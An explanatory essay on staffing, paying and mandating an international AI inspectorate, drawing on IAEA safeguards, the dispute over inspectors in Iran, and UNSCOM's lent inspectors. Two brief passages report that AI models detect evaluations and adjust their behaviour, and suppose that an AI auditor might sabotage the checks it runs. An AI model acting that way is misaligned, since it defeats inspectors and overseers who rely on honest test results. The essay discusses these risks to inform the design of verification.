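# How to staff, pay and mandate an international AI inspection body

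## What an AI inspection body needs from its staff and its mandate

An international AI inspection body, or inspectorate, would employ staff to check, on site or remotely, whether companies and states keep to agreed limits on advanced AI. Its mandate would set out what the staff may examine, when, and to whom they report. No such body exists. Researchers have proposed several, mostly modelled on arms control, and companies have accepted some voluntary checks. In September 2026, the heads of leading American AI firms agreed with President Trump on safety standards that include independent audits (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026).

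Many technical researchers hope that hardware will do most of the work of checking compliance with AI agreements. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification. Three rely on devices (security features inside AI chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors such as power meters) and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work). They expect a determined state could get round the devices until researchers improve them substantially. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that wider access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for the missing technology. An agreement signed in the next few years would therefore depend heavily on human inspectors, and how far anyone could trust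 their findings would depend largely on who was chosen.

### What an inspector would do

An inspection body's work depends on what the agreement limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI, has published a full draft agreement (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic a chip performs). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility, and inspectors would at first have standing physical access to the chips.

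At a data centre, an inspector would compare the identifiers on the chips with the declared inventory, look for tampering, and read logs of what the chips had been doing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists these tasks among others, and notes that the logs would need rules on chip design. The total computation is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the number of seconds they run. A hall of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach 10²⁴ operations in 200,000 seconds, a little over two days, so a three-day gap in the logs could hide a forbidden run of that size. This is a problem for periodic visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot give continuous coverage.

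Inside an AI company, inspectors would read code and training records, test models, and ask employees what they had been working on. Interviews rely on the difficulty of getting many people to tell the same false story, and Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests placing full-time auditors inside the companies, modelled on the resident inspectors whom the American nuclear regulator has stationed at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

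### Measuring material and judging capability

Most proposals take as their model the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The IAEA explains that its inspectors mostly take measurements, which involves counting and weighing items, taking radiation readings and sending small samples to laboratories. Its *A day in the life of a nuclear safeguards inspector* describes them standing on a bridge over a cooling pond and checking the spent fuel assemblies below through a camera. The uncertainty of the measurements is also known, and Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, puts it at 1–10% for radiation readings and 0.1–1% for laboratory analysis.

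IAEA inspectors also have a number to measure against. The agency's "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium it is 8 kg, according to the glossary that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. If a store holds 400 kg of plutonium and the measurement is accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is 4 kg, or half a significant quantity. At 5%, the uncertainty is 20 kg, which is enough to worry about, so the inspector knows to ask for a better measurement.

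The 8 kg figure for plutonium is itself a judgement, and the glossary warns against confusing it with a critical mass. But specialists made that judgement in advance, so the inspector on the bridge does not have to. Plutonium also does not become more potent from one year to the next.

Limits on computing power only partly succeed in giving AI a similar number. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities. They also expect models trained at any fixed scale to grow more capable as algorithms and data improve, so a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow more capable models every year. Baker and colleagues add that technical rules in general have this weakness, since a model can satisfy "fewer than X operations" and still have the capability that the rule's drafters feared. Somebody then has to examine the model itself. *How Should We "Inspect"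 Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes this as a change from asking whether a substance is present to asking "is this capability dangerous?"

There is no standard unit for how dangerous an AI model is. If a model completes thirty of an inspector's hundred hacking tasks, whether that is alarming depends on how closely the tasks resemble real attacks, what a more skilful tester would have got the model to do with another month, and how well defended the likely targets are. Unlike nuclear fuel, a model may also behave differently under test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. It argues that full access to a model's training logs and weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour) does not solve the problem.

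Unlike an assay, which a second laboratory can repeat, a test of an AI model can lead two honest experts to different conclusions. A government that dislikes a finding can therefore easily reply that the inspector was mistaken or biased, and the finding is about as credible as the inspector who signed it.

Nuclear inspection also takes judgement, and some AI inspection is mechanical. Hilario Munyaradzi, who trains nuclear inspectors, told the IAEA that they need "adaptability and good judgement", and inspectors in any field have to interpret a broken seal or an odd gap in camera footage. Counting chips is nearly as mechanical as counting fuel assemblies. An agreement that limited only computing power would need fewer inspectors with expert judgement than one that limited capabilities, though its drafters would have to keep revising the limit.

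### Acceptance, competence, motivation

An AI inspection body has to meet three requirements, and meeting two does not make up for missing the third. Powerful states and companies must accept it, which means letting its inspectors in and responding to their findings. Its staff must be competent enough to notice what is wrong. They must also be motivated to look hard and report what they find, even when the report will annoy whoever pays them now or might hire them later.

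Even well-designed inspections can stop when a state no longer accepts them, as happened under New START, the American–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty set out detailed inspection rights, and both sides had competent inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Russia halted on-site inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, with President Putin citing Western support for Ukraine. In June 2023 the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. In that account, the dispute had nothing to do with the inspectors' skill or honesty. Commercial concerns can also block inspections before a regime starts. The same study notes that the United States rejected a proposed verification method for the Biological Weapons Convention partly out of concern for proprietary information.

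Many public bodies are weak on competence. The European Union's AI Office has legal authority, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) questions whether it has enough expertise compared with specialised private organisations, especially on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Officials who cannot design their own tests end up relying on the company's. Expertise in AI also becomes outdated quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months, while the procedures that chemical-weapons inspectors adopted in 1997 still largely apply.

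Suppose an auditing firm employs former engineers from the leading AI companies, and governments and companies both welcome it. The company under inspection pays the firm's fees and can choose another firm next year. The engineers have the skill to find a breach, but they may report it as an "area for improvement" because calling it a breach could lose the firm its client.

Some of these failures are easier for outsiders to see than others. When Russia closed its bases to inspectors, everyone knew that inspection had stopped. But an inspectorate that lacks competence or motivation keeps making visits and issuing clean reports, and those reports look the same as the ones a good inspectorate would issue if everyone complied.

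### Whom the inspector answers to

The states that set up an inspectorate face what economists call a principal-agent problem. The states are the principals and the inspector is their agent. Because they cannot watch all of the inspector's work, they cannot easily tell a week of hard testing from a week of minimal effort. One remedy is a backcheck, a second, independent measurement that tests whether the first inspector reported truthfully. Backchecks work best on things that can be measured twice, so they suit chip counts better than judgments about capability.

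An inspector may also have reason to serve interests other than the inspection body's. Capture is the drift of an overseer towards serving the interests of those it oversees, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists capture by industry among the risks for an international AI body. Capture can happen without bribery, through the movement of staff between an overseer and the organisations it oversees, known as the revolving door. An inspector who hopes to work for a company in two years has reason to stay on good terms with it now. Secondment, in which a government or company lends an employee to another body but continues to pay or employ them, raises a related worry, because the employee has reason to favour the organisation that will decide their next promotion.

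One practical way to distinguish inspection bodies is by who can dismiss the inspector. In a treaty inspectorate, it is usually an international official whom the member states choose jointly. The IAEA's director general, for instance, needs a two-thirds majority of its board and the approval of its general conference to be appointed, so no single state can formally dismiss an inspector. A national regulator's staff answer to one government, which can replace their leadership or cut their budget. A private auditor answers to the client, who can decline to renew the contract.

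Some treaties have no separate inspection body, and the parties send their own officials to check one another (party-on-party inspection). Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that two-country agreements use this model 95% of the time. Agreements among many countries use institutional inspection, by the staff of an international organisation, in 47.4% of cases. They argue that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as political. That is plausible, but their data cover only which model states chose, not whether anyone believed the findings. Baker and colleagues say that an inspected state may more easily trust a third party not to steal its secrets, but that a third party takes longer to set up and lacks the intelligence services of a major power.

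### The trouble with experts

The requirements conflict most over whom to hire. Scher puts the number of researchers who matter to frontier AI in the thousands or tens of thousands, which he sees as good news because inspectors would have a limited number of people to watch. But an inspectorate would have to recruit from much the same group. Most people who could recognise a disguised training run learned how at a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, and many of them have worked for, or hold shares in, the firms they would inspect. Industry also pays them several times an international inspector's salary. A rule against all such ties would protect the inspectorate's reputation but leave it short of people who understand what they are inspecting.

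Nationality makes it harder to choose inspectors, because most frontier development takes place in the United States and China. An engineer who has spent ten years at an American company might satisfy Washington but look like a likely spy to Beijing, and a Chinese engineer would meet the same suspicion in the United States. The suspicion is reasonable, because the knowledge that lets an inspector spot a hidden training method also lets them understand it and take it home. Treaties commonly deal with this through designation, in which a state accepts or rejects each named inspector before they may work there. Designation keeps out spies, but a state with something to hide can also use it to keep out the most capable inspectors.

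Baker and colleagues mention two partial solutions. A national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews, though few of them are likely to have experience with frontier AI. AI systems might eventually do some of the auditing, with the advantage that their memory of confidential material can be wiped afterwards. Scher, who proposes AI review of company code, warns that the reviewing system might be manipulated or might sabotage the check. Rival states would also have to agree on whom they trust to build it.

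Limiting what inspectors see can make inspections more acceptable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to protect trade secrets. That would be enough to detect tampered hardware, but an expert on model behaviour could do little under this limit, because they need to follow up one result with another test.

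| Design choice | Main options | What hangs on it |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects inspectors | Their own government; an international secretariat; the inspected company | Whether rivals believe the findings |
| Who pays them | Pooled state contributions; a lender, under secondment; the inspected company | Whose displeasure they fear |
| How long they serve | Short fixed term; renewable term; full career | Fresh expertise against experience and independence |
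| Who may reject or dismiss them | The inspected state; the head of the secretariat; member states by vote; a client | Protection from spies against protection from pressure |
| What they may see | A yes-or-no result; samples of chips and logs; code, models and staff | Room for expert judgement against the risk of leaks |
| What they may publish | Nothing; a finding of compliance or breach; full reasons | Whether outsiders can notice a buried finding |
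| Who checks their work | Nobody; a colleague; a separate team with its own access | Whether careless or dishonest reports come to light |

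## The IAEA and the states' power over its inspectors

The IAEA hires its own inspectors and forbids them to take orders from any government. But every state they inspect can reject individual inspectors, and the member states together set the agency's budget and vote on what to do with its findings. An "IAEA for AI" that faithfully copied this arrangement would bar its inspectors from taking government orders but leave states with these same powers.

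The IAEA is a poor guide to how the most powerful states would behave under inspection. Its standard rules apply to countries that promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), never to acquire nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises made no such promise, and they accept only limited inspections under voluntary agreements. An AI agreement would mainly restrict the United States and China, which are both among those five.

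### Hiring and paying the inspectors

The agency's secretariat has about 2,560 staff from more than 125 countries, according to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Secretariat* (2021). Inspectors belong to the Department of Safeguards. "Safeguards" are the agency's checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under Article VII of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, the "paramount consideration" in recruiting staff must be efficiency, technical competence and integrity. Subject to that, the agency must consider what each member contributes and recruit as widely across the world as it can.

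Article VII also forbids the Director General and staff from seeking or receiving instructions from anyone outside the agency. Member states promise not to try to influence them. The article sets no penalty for a government that pressures one of its own nationals, although two-thirds of the members can vote to suspend a state that persistently violates the Statute. Day to day, the ban depends on the staff, who must "resist political pressure in decision making" under the IAEA's standards of conduct.

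The Statute requires the agency to keep its permanent staff to a minimum. Most professional staff therefore work on fixed-term contracts, and the agency normally caps how long they can stay, with exceptions for people it badly needs. Turnover brings in recent technical knowledge, but it also means that many inspectors will need another job within a few years, quite possibly with their own government or its nuclear industry.

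New inspectors take a long introductory course, with practice at nuclear sites, before they work alone. Governments also second specialists to the agency and keep paying them. These "cost-free experts", as the agency calls them, supply skills that the regular budget might not cover. But the governments best placed to lend them are those with large nuclear programmes, so the agency's competence depends partly on what a few members choose to offer.

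Member states control the regular budget too. The Director General drafts it, and the Board of Governors, a committee of 35 member states, submits it to the General Conference of all members. Each body needs a two-thirds majority to set the amount. If all 35 governors vote, 12 of them can block an increase. The agency divides the safeguards bill among its members on a scale modelled on United Nations contributions. An inspected member therefore pays no separate inspection fee that it could withhold, but it can join other members in keeping the whole budget down.

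### How a state accepts or rejects an inspector

The IAEA's Statute lets the agency designate inspectors "after consultation with the State" and gives them access "at all times to all places and data" they need to account for nuclear material. But these rights apply only as far as each inspection agreement includes them, and the standard agreement under the NPT grants narrower ones. Its model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, requires the agency to obtain the state's consent to each inspector.

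The Director General first sends the state an official's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. The state has 30 days to reply. If it accepts, the Director General may designate the official as an inspector for that state, and the state must issue any necessary visa as quickly as possible. If it objects, the agency must propose somebody else. The state can also object at any time after accepting an inspector, and the agency must then withdraw the designation immediately.

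The text does not require a state to give a reason for refusing an inspector. If a state refuses inspectors repeatedly, and the refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board "with a view to appropriate action". The text does not define how many refusals count as repeated, or what action would be appropriate. An IAEA document on inspectors that predates the model agreement contains the same steps.

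States want this power chiefly to protect themselves against spies. A state can turn away an inspector it suspects without giving a reason, so it need not prove anything or accuse another government of spying. Other clauses offer similar reassurance by letting the state send escorts with the inspectors and insist that the agency study especially sensitive designs on the state's premises. The state is normally told of a visit, and given the inspectors' names, at least 24 hours ahead for the most sensitive plants and at least a week ahead for most others, though the agency may make some routine visits unannounced.

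A state can also use its power to reject inspectors to weaken inspection. It could accept ten competent generalists and reject the two people who know most about centrifuges. The number of visits would stay the same, so it would be hard to show that the rejections "impede" inspection. Inspectors may also notice which colleagues get rejected. Someone who has spent years learning one country's programme has a career reason to avoid irritating its officials, though it is hard to find evidence of how often this changes what inspectors do. A large agency can send a substitute for a rejected inspector, but an AI inspectorate would find that harder because it would recruit from a much smaller pool.

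### Why inspectors missed Iraq's programme

Before 1991, the main problem with inspections in Iraq was where inspectors went and what they looked for. IAEA inspectors returned after the Gulf War, alongside the first of two special commissions that the UN created to disarm the country, and discovered that Iraq had come much closer to a nuclear weapon than they had suspected. Trevor Findlay, an Australian scholar of arms control, writes in Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (2022) that Iraq had built an entire second set of nuclear facilities near the declared ones that inspectors had been visiting.

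The mandate explains part of this failure. Under the IAEA's model agreement, routine inspectors may go only to "strategic points" fixed in advance and see only the accounting records. The agreement also caps their time at a sixth of one inspector's working year for a reactor. For a large plant handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the cap is 30 × √E inspector-days a year, where E is the amount of material in "effective kilograms" (for plutonium, simply its weight). A plant with 400 kg of plutonium can receive up to 600 inspector-days and one with 1,600 kg up to 1,200, so four times the plutonium allows only twice the inspection. More important for Iraq, the formula counts only facilities and material that the agency knows about, so a secret plant adds no inspection time.

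Yet the agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities and does not clearly confine the agency to declared sites. If a state's information is inadequate, the agency can seek a "special inspection", which may take inspectors to other places. It must first consult the state and obtain its agreement to the extra access. If the state refuses, the Board can call on it to act without delay, but only if the Board considers the action "essential and urgent".

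Lawyers still disagree about how far this power reached. Findlay notes that South Africa proposed in the early 1970s to restrict safeguards to declared material. The other negotiators rejected the idea because a cheat could leave things out of its declaration, which suggests that they meant the agency to look further. *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014), a reply to a former IAEA lawyer, argues instead that the standard agreement alone does not authorise a search for undeclared material, and that the Board adopted the wider interpretation only after the discovery in Iraq frightened it. Some governments had similar doubts. *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013) reproduces a Board record containing an objection that the Board had required "completeness" for only two countries, and that Brazil had expressed reservations both times.

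Inspectors can check whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that what it contains is accurate, and whether it is complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. The IAEA concentrated on correctness, and this became a habit. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of Findlay's history of safeguards, officials thought that a secret programme would have to take its nuclear material from declared sites, where inspectors would notice the loss. They hoped that national intelligence services would alert them to anything else. Many in the agency also assumed that no state would build a second fuel cycle in secret, and that states would object if the secretariat asked for special inspections.

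The effect of incentives is harder to document. An inspector in Iraq who asked about the building next door had no right to enter it. To pursue the question, the inspector had to involve superiors in Vienna, then the Iraqi government and possibly the Board, based only on a suspicion. An inspector who took the planned measurements and found the records in order had done the job. These incentives probably discouraged curiosity, but an inspector with no personal stake would have had no more right to enter the building, so the Iraqi case does not show how much the incentives mattered.

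The reforms give a better idea of how to divide the blame between the IAEA's habits and its limited legal authority. According to the IAEA's own account, it could introduce some of the new measures under existing agreements, while others required new legal authority. It could therefore have adopted the first group before 1991, and the fact that it did not is good evidence that habit mattered. But bolder inspectors would not have been enough, because the other measures required authority the agency did not have.

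That authority came in the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts it has to declare much more, including nuclear research and manufacturing that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors gain "complementary access" to more locations, so they can look for activities the state has not declared. They may not use this access to check everything routinely. *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, from PNNL, an American government laboratory that trains people in safeguards, quotes the clause that forbids the agency to verify the extra information "mechanistically or systematically" and allows access "on a selective basis".

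The protocol also changed how inspectors are designated. If a state does not reject a proposed inspector within three months, the agency may treat its silence as consent. This prevents a government from blocking an inspector by not replying, but it can still reject one. The protocol is also optional. Iran, for instance, signed it but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

Findlay reported that the agency had also become better at preparing and debriefing inspectors, in a talk summarised in the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *Transforming Nuclear Safeguards Culture*. Debriefing matters because an inspector may notice something odd that the form has no place to record.

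### Iran's quarrel with the inspectors

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced IAEA inspectors. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Rafael Grossi (2023), the agency's head, said they had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". He estimated that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors in the country. He condemned the decision as "disproportionate and unprecedented" but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

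Iran's foreign ministry called the removals retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Iran thus used a safeguard against spies to retaliate for the conduct of four governments rather than for anything the inspectors had done. It could do this because the procedure doesn't require a state to give reasons. Grossi appealed to Tehran to reconsider. Two months later he was still calling the loss a "very serious blow", according to VOA.

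A much larger break followed in 2025. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations because it had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped all verification in Iran when the attacks began (IAEA, 2025). Later that month Iran used a new law to suspend cooperation with the agency. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran cited safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

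Inspectors then regained some access. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo in September 2025 on how inspections would resume, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). War broke out again on 28 February 2026. In June, after the United States and Iran had signed a memorandum on ending the war, Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) raised hopes that inspectors would return again. The inspectors did not get back into the bombed sites.

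Iran bases its accusation of bias largely on the agency's silence about the attacks. In late November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, argued that the agency cannot demand to inspect facilities under threat while refusing to condemn strikes on them, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) also quotes Iran's mission in Vienna complaining of "unprofessional, unobjective, semi-technical, and politically influenced reporting".

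The espionage charge is more serious. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, from the Substack newsletter Savage Minds, reports that Iran has accused Grossi of passing sensitive information about its facilities to the United States and Israel, and has argued that inspections during the war would gather intelligence for further strikes. The newsletter presents these as Iran's claims and is not strong evidence that Grossi leaked anything.

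The worry about targeting would remain even if nothing leaked. The model agreement forbids the agency to pass inspection data to other states, but it makes an exception for specific information that the Board needs, and the United States sits on the Board. An honest report on which plants still work and where the uranium is could help an attacker. A list of the data centres where a country keeps its AI chips would carry a similar risk.

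The agency has replied mainly by restating what it needs to verify. In a report of 13 November 2026 it acknowledged that the attacks had "created an unprecedented situation" and suggested "incremental steps" towards inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It insisted that it had to resume verification without further delay. Its inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but had no access to other facilities, so the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material.

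Before the attacks of June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. By the IAEA's measure, that is enough for ten weapons if Iran enriches it further. The agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, but nobody has been able to verify this.

Neither side had moved by the end of November. At a Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Ten days later Eslami repeated that the agency must first condemn the attacks. He said Iran had no objection in principle to readmitting inspectors everywhere and had suspended access as a wartime security measure.

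### From the inspector to the Security Council

Under Article XII of the Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* says the report first goes through the deputy director general for safeguards. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports the matter to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

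Politics can enter even before a report reaches the Board. A missing seal or an unexplained particle of uranium rarely proves a violation, so senior officials have to judge when a series of unsatisfactory answers amounts to one. The Director General makes the final decision, and works under the Board's control for a four-year term that the Board can renew. This exposes the office to pressure, though it does not show that any Director General has softened a report.

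The Board consists of governments. The outgoing Board chooses 13 of the 35 members, largely for their advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the others. The Board can find a state in non-compliance by a simple majority. The Statute provides that it "shall report" such a finding to the Security Council, but sets no deadline. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion article, describes Iran's case. The agency had been investigating the uranium traces since 2018. The Board found non-compliance in June 2025, then put off the report in September, November and the following March. It voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after its finding.

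The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger opposed and eight abstentions. According to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), little is likely to come of the referral, because Russia and China can veto any action by the Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, told AFP that the referral was "an exercise in futility". Russia, China and Iran jointly declared that the decision had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter.

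The same procedure had a much greater effect in 2006. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it did not comply. The rules for reporting a violation were the same in 2026, but two permanent members had already voted against the referral, whereas none used its veto in 2006.

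If a state shuts inspectors out, the model agreement still allows the Board to report it when the agency cannot verify that the state has diverted no nuclear material. The agency does not have to find a bomb. An AI agreement would need a similar rule, because otherwise a government could avoid an adverse finding by closing its data centres to inspectors. However, such a rule only brings the case to the Security Council.

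### Technical reputation and dependence on members

There is a reasonable case that the agency's technical reputation protects it. Its inspectors publish conclusions that powerful members dislike, and critics find it hard to argue with measurements. In September 2026 the four Western powers praised its "professional, independent, and impartial work" in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). Their praise is weak evidence because they welcomed the agency's finding. Russia and China provide stronger evidence, because they appealed to the same ideal of an apolitical technical agency when they opposed the referral.

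In an interview in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (Gevorgyan, 2026), former IAEA official Tariq Rauf says people should distinguish the agency's secretariat from the member states, which fund the agency and instruct its Director General. On this view, the Board can make a biased decision without the inspectors being biased. Iran does not accept the distinction and has not let the inspectors in, despite their reputation for sound measurement.

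The other view is that members constrain the agency long before it reports anything. Findlay describes the secretariat's dilemma between autonomy and deference to the states that fund it. These states have resisted efforts to widen inspection. According to the IAEA, some governors had reservations when the Board discussed the post-Iraq reforms in March 1995. In 2013 the secretariat presented a plan to tailor inspections to each country as a whole, instead of treating each facility separately. Laura Rockwood, in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, calls the reaction "decidedly vitriolic". Some members used the occasion to question measures the agency had applied since the early 1990s.

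Members can also put pressure on the agency through its budget. Savage Minds reports an Iranian allegation that the United States threatened to cut the budget to prevent Israel's full suspension after Israel attacked an Iraqi nuclear installation in 1981. Iran cites declassified American documents. Iran has an obvious interest in making this claim, but the budget rules make such a threat possible.

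The IAEA's reputation seems to protect its inspectors' findings better than their access. Iran has attacked the agency's motives and kept its inspectors out, but governments on several continents still rely on its estimate of Iran's uranium stockpile. An AI inspectorate would have fewer measurements to support its findings, so it could expect less protection for them. States' power over inspectors is also easy to underestimate, because it can limit inspections without any government refusing one. Before 1991 the agency could request special inspections, but officials who expected states to object had little reason to try.

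## UNSCOM and UNMOVIC, inspectors lent by governments and inspectors hired by the UN

The UN sent two inspection bodies to Iraq, one after the other, with nearly the same task but staffed differently. The first, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM, 1991–1999), used inspectors whom governments lent and kept paying. The second, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), hired and trained its own inspectors. Each had to find and dispose of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and any missiles with a range above 150 km, and to make sure Iraq did not rebuild them. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme.

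The UN replaced UNSCOM, whose inspectors were lent by governments, with UNMOVIC, which hired its own, after newspapers reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's teams to spy on Iraq. Few cases allow such a direct comparison between lent and hired inspectors, although the two bodies also differed in many other ways.

### What governments lent

When the Security Council created UNSCOM in April 1991, just after the Gulf War, no international body had run a system of inspections for chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles. The UN did not have the specialists, so UNSCOM asked governments for them. According to UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), most came from national defence laboratories and from the teams advising diplomats at disarmament talks in Geneva. Their governments paid their salaries, while UNSCOM paid for travel and daily expenses.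 The first UNSCOM team was in Iraq by June.

Governments also lent aircraft, laboratories, detection equipment and secure radios, and supplied intelligence. They gave inspectors coordinates and diagrams of suspect sites and flew surveillance aircraft over Iraq for UNSCOM. Two states shared satellite and aerial images, which helped show that Iraq was moving weapons components and destroying some of them in secret. The UN could not have bought most of this in 1991.

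UNSCOM had little money. The Security Council had decided that Iraq should pay UNSCOM's costs, which it could do from oil sales under UN control, but Iraq refused to sell oil on those terms until 1996. UNSCOM relied on frozen Iraqi assets and donations, and had spent nearly $120 million of this money by October 1996. That month its chairman warned that it would have to start closing down in January. Iraq had nearly forced UNSCOM to close by refusing to make the sales that were supposed to fund it. An AI inspectorate funded by a levy on new data centres or chip sales might have the same weakness.

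UNSCOM finally began to receive 0.8% of the proceeds from Iraqi oil sales at the end of 1996. It could then pay for aircraft and other services it had been borrowing, but governments still supplied most of its specialists.

These borrowed inspectors achieved a lot. In March 1999 a UN review panel credited UNSCOM with destroying or otherwise accounting for 817 of the 819 banned missiles that Iraq had imported. UNSCOM had also supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 filled and unfilled chemical munitions and over 600 tonnes of chemical agent. It also uncovered Iraq's biological weapons programme, the full extent of which Iraq had concealed until 1995.

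The governments that lent inspectors to UNSCOM decided whom to send and for how long. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a chapter that UNMOVIC's staff wrote as the body closed in 2007, reports that many countries offered their best experts in the early years and less experienced people later. A small core kept returning, but UNSCOM often could not get the same inspectors back for a follow-up visit. Their replacements spent much of their time learning about the site and the Iraqis who ran it. Chief inspectors had three days of training in Bahrain before a mission, and everybody else learned on the job.

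### The spying reports

Iraq had complained for years that UNSCOM was gathering intelligence for hostile governments, and for a time it banned American inspectors. In January 1999 The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. In March the Post reported that, in a separate operation, American technicians had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, without UNSCOM's knowledge.

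Scott Ritter, an American former Marine intelligence officer who led UNSCOM's investigation of how Iraq concealed its weapons, gave the best-known insider account. According to Ritter, UNSCOM began listening to Iraqi radio traffic for a legitimate reason, to catch security units moving weapons and documents before an inspection, but the United States later took over the operation and used it for its own purposes. Ritter had resigned in August 1998 because he thought Washington and the Security Council were holding inspectors back, so he was not opposed to intrusive inspection.

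Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who then chaired UNSCOM, denied letting it serve any purpose except disarmament. The American government said publicly that it had helped UNSCOM, at UNSCOM's request, to get past Iraqi concealment. Unnamed American officials confirmed parts of the story to reporters. The denials and the accusations are partly compatible, since a recording of Iraqi guards discussing where to hide a crate may also help someone find the president they guard.

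Lending staff and equipment made this kind of abuse easier. Equipment usually arrived in Iraq with people from the country that supplied it, according to UNMOVIC, and governments provided technicians to run the communications. An organisation that cannot build or inspect its own radios has to trust whoever brings them. But hiring the inspectors directly would not have stopped anyone from hiding an antenna in lent equipment. To prevent that, the UN would have needed to buy its own equipment, or at least have its own engineers take the lent equipment apart.

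The inspections had already stopped when the spying reports appeared. Butler had reported in December 1998 that Iraq was not cooperating, the inspectors left on 16 December, and American and British bombing began the same day. But the reports made it much harder to send UNSCOM back. UNMOVIC later wrote of a "strong perception" that UNSCOM was under the influence of the United States and, to a lesser degree, Britain.

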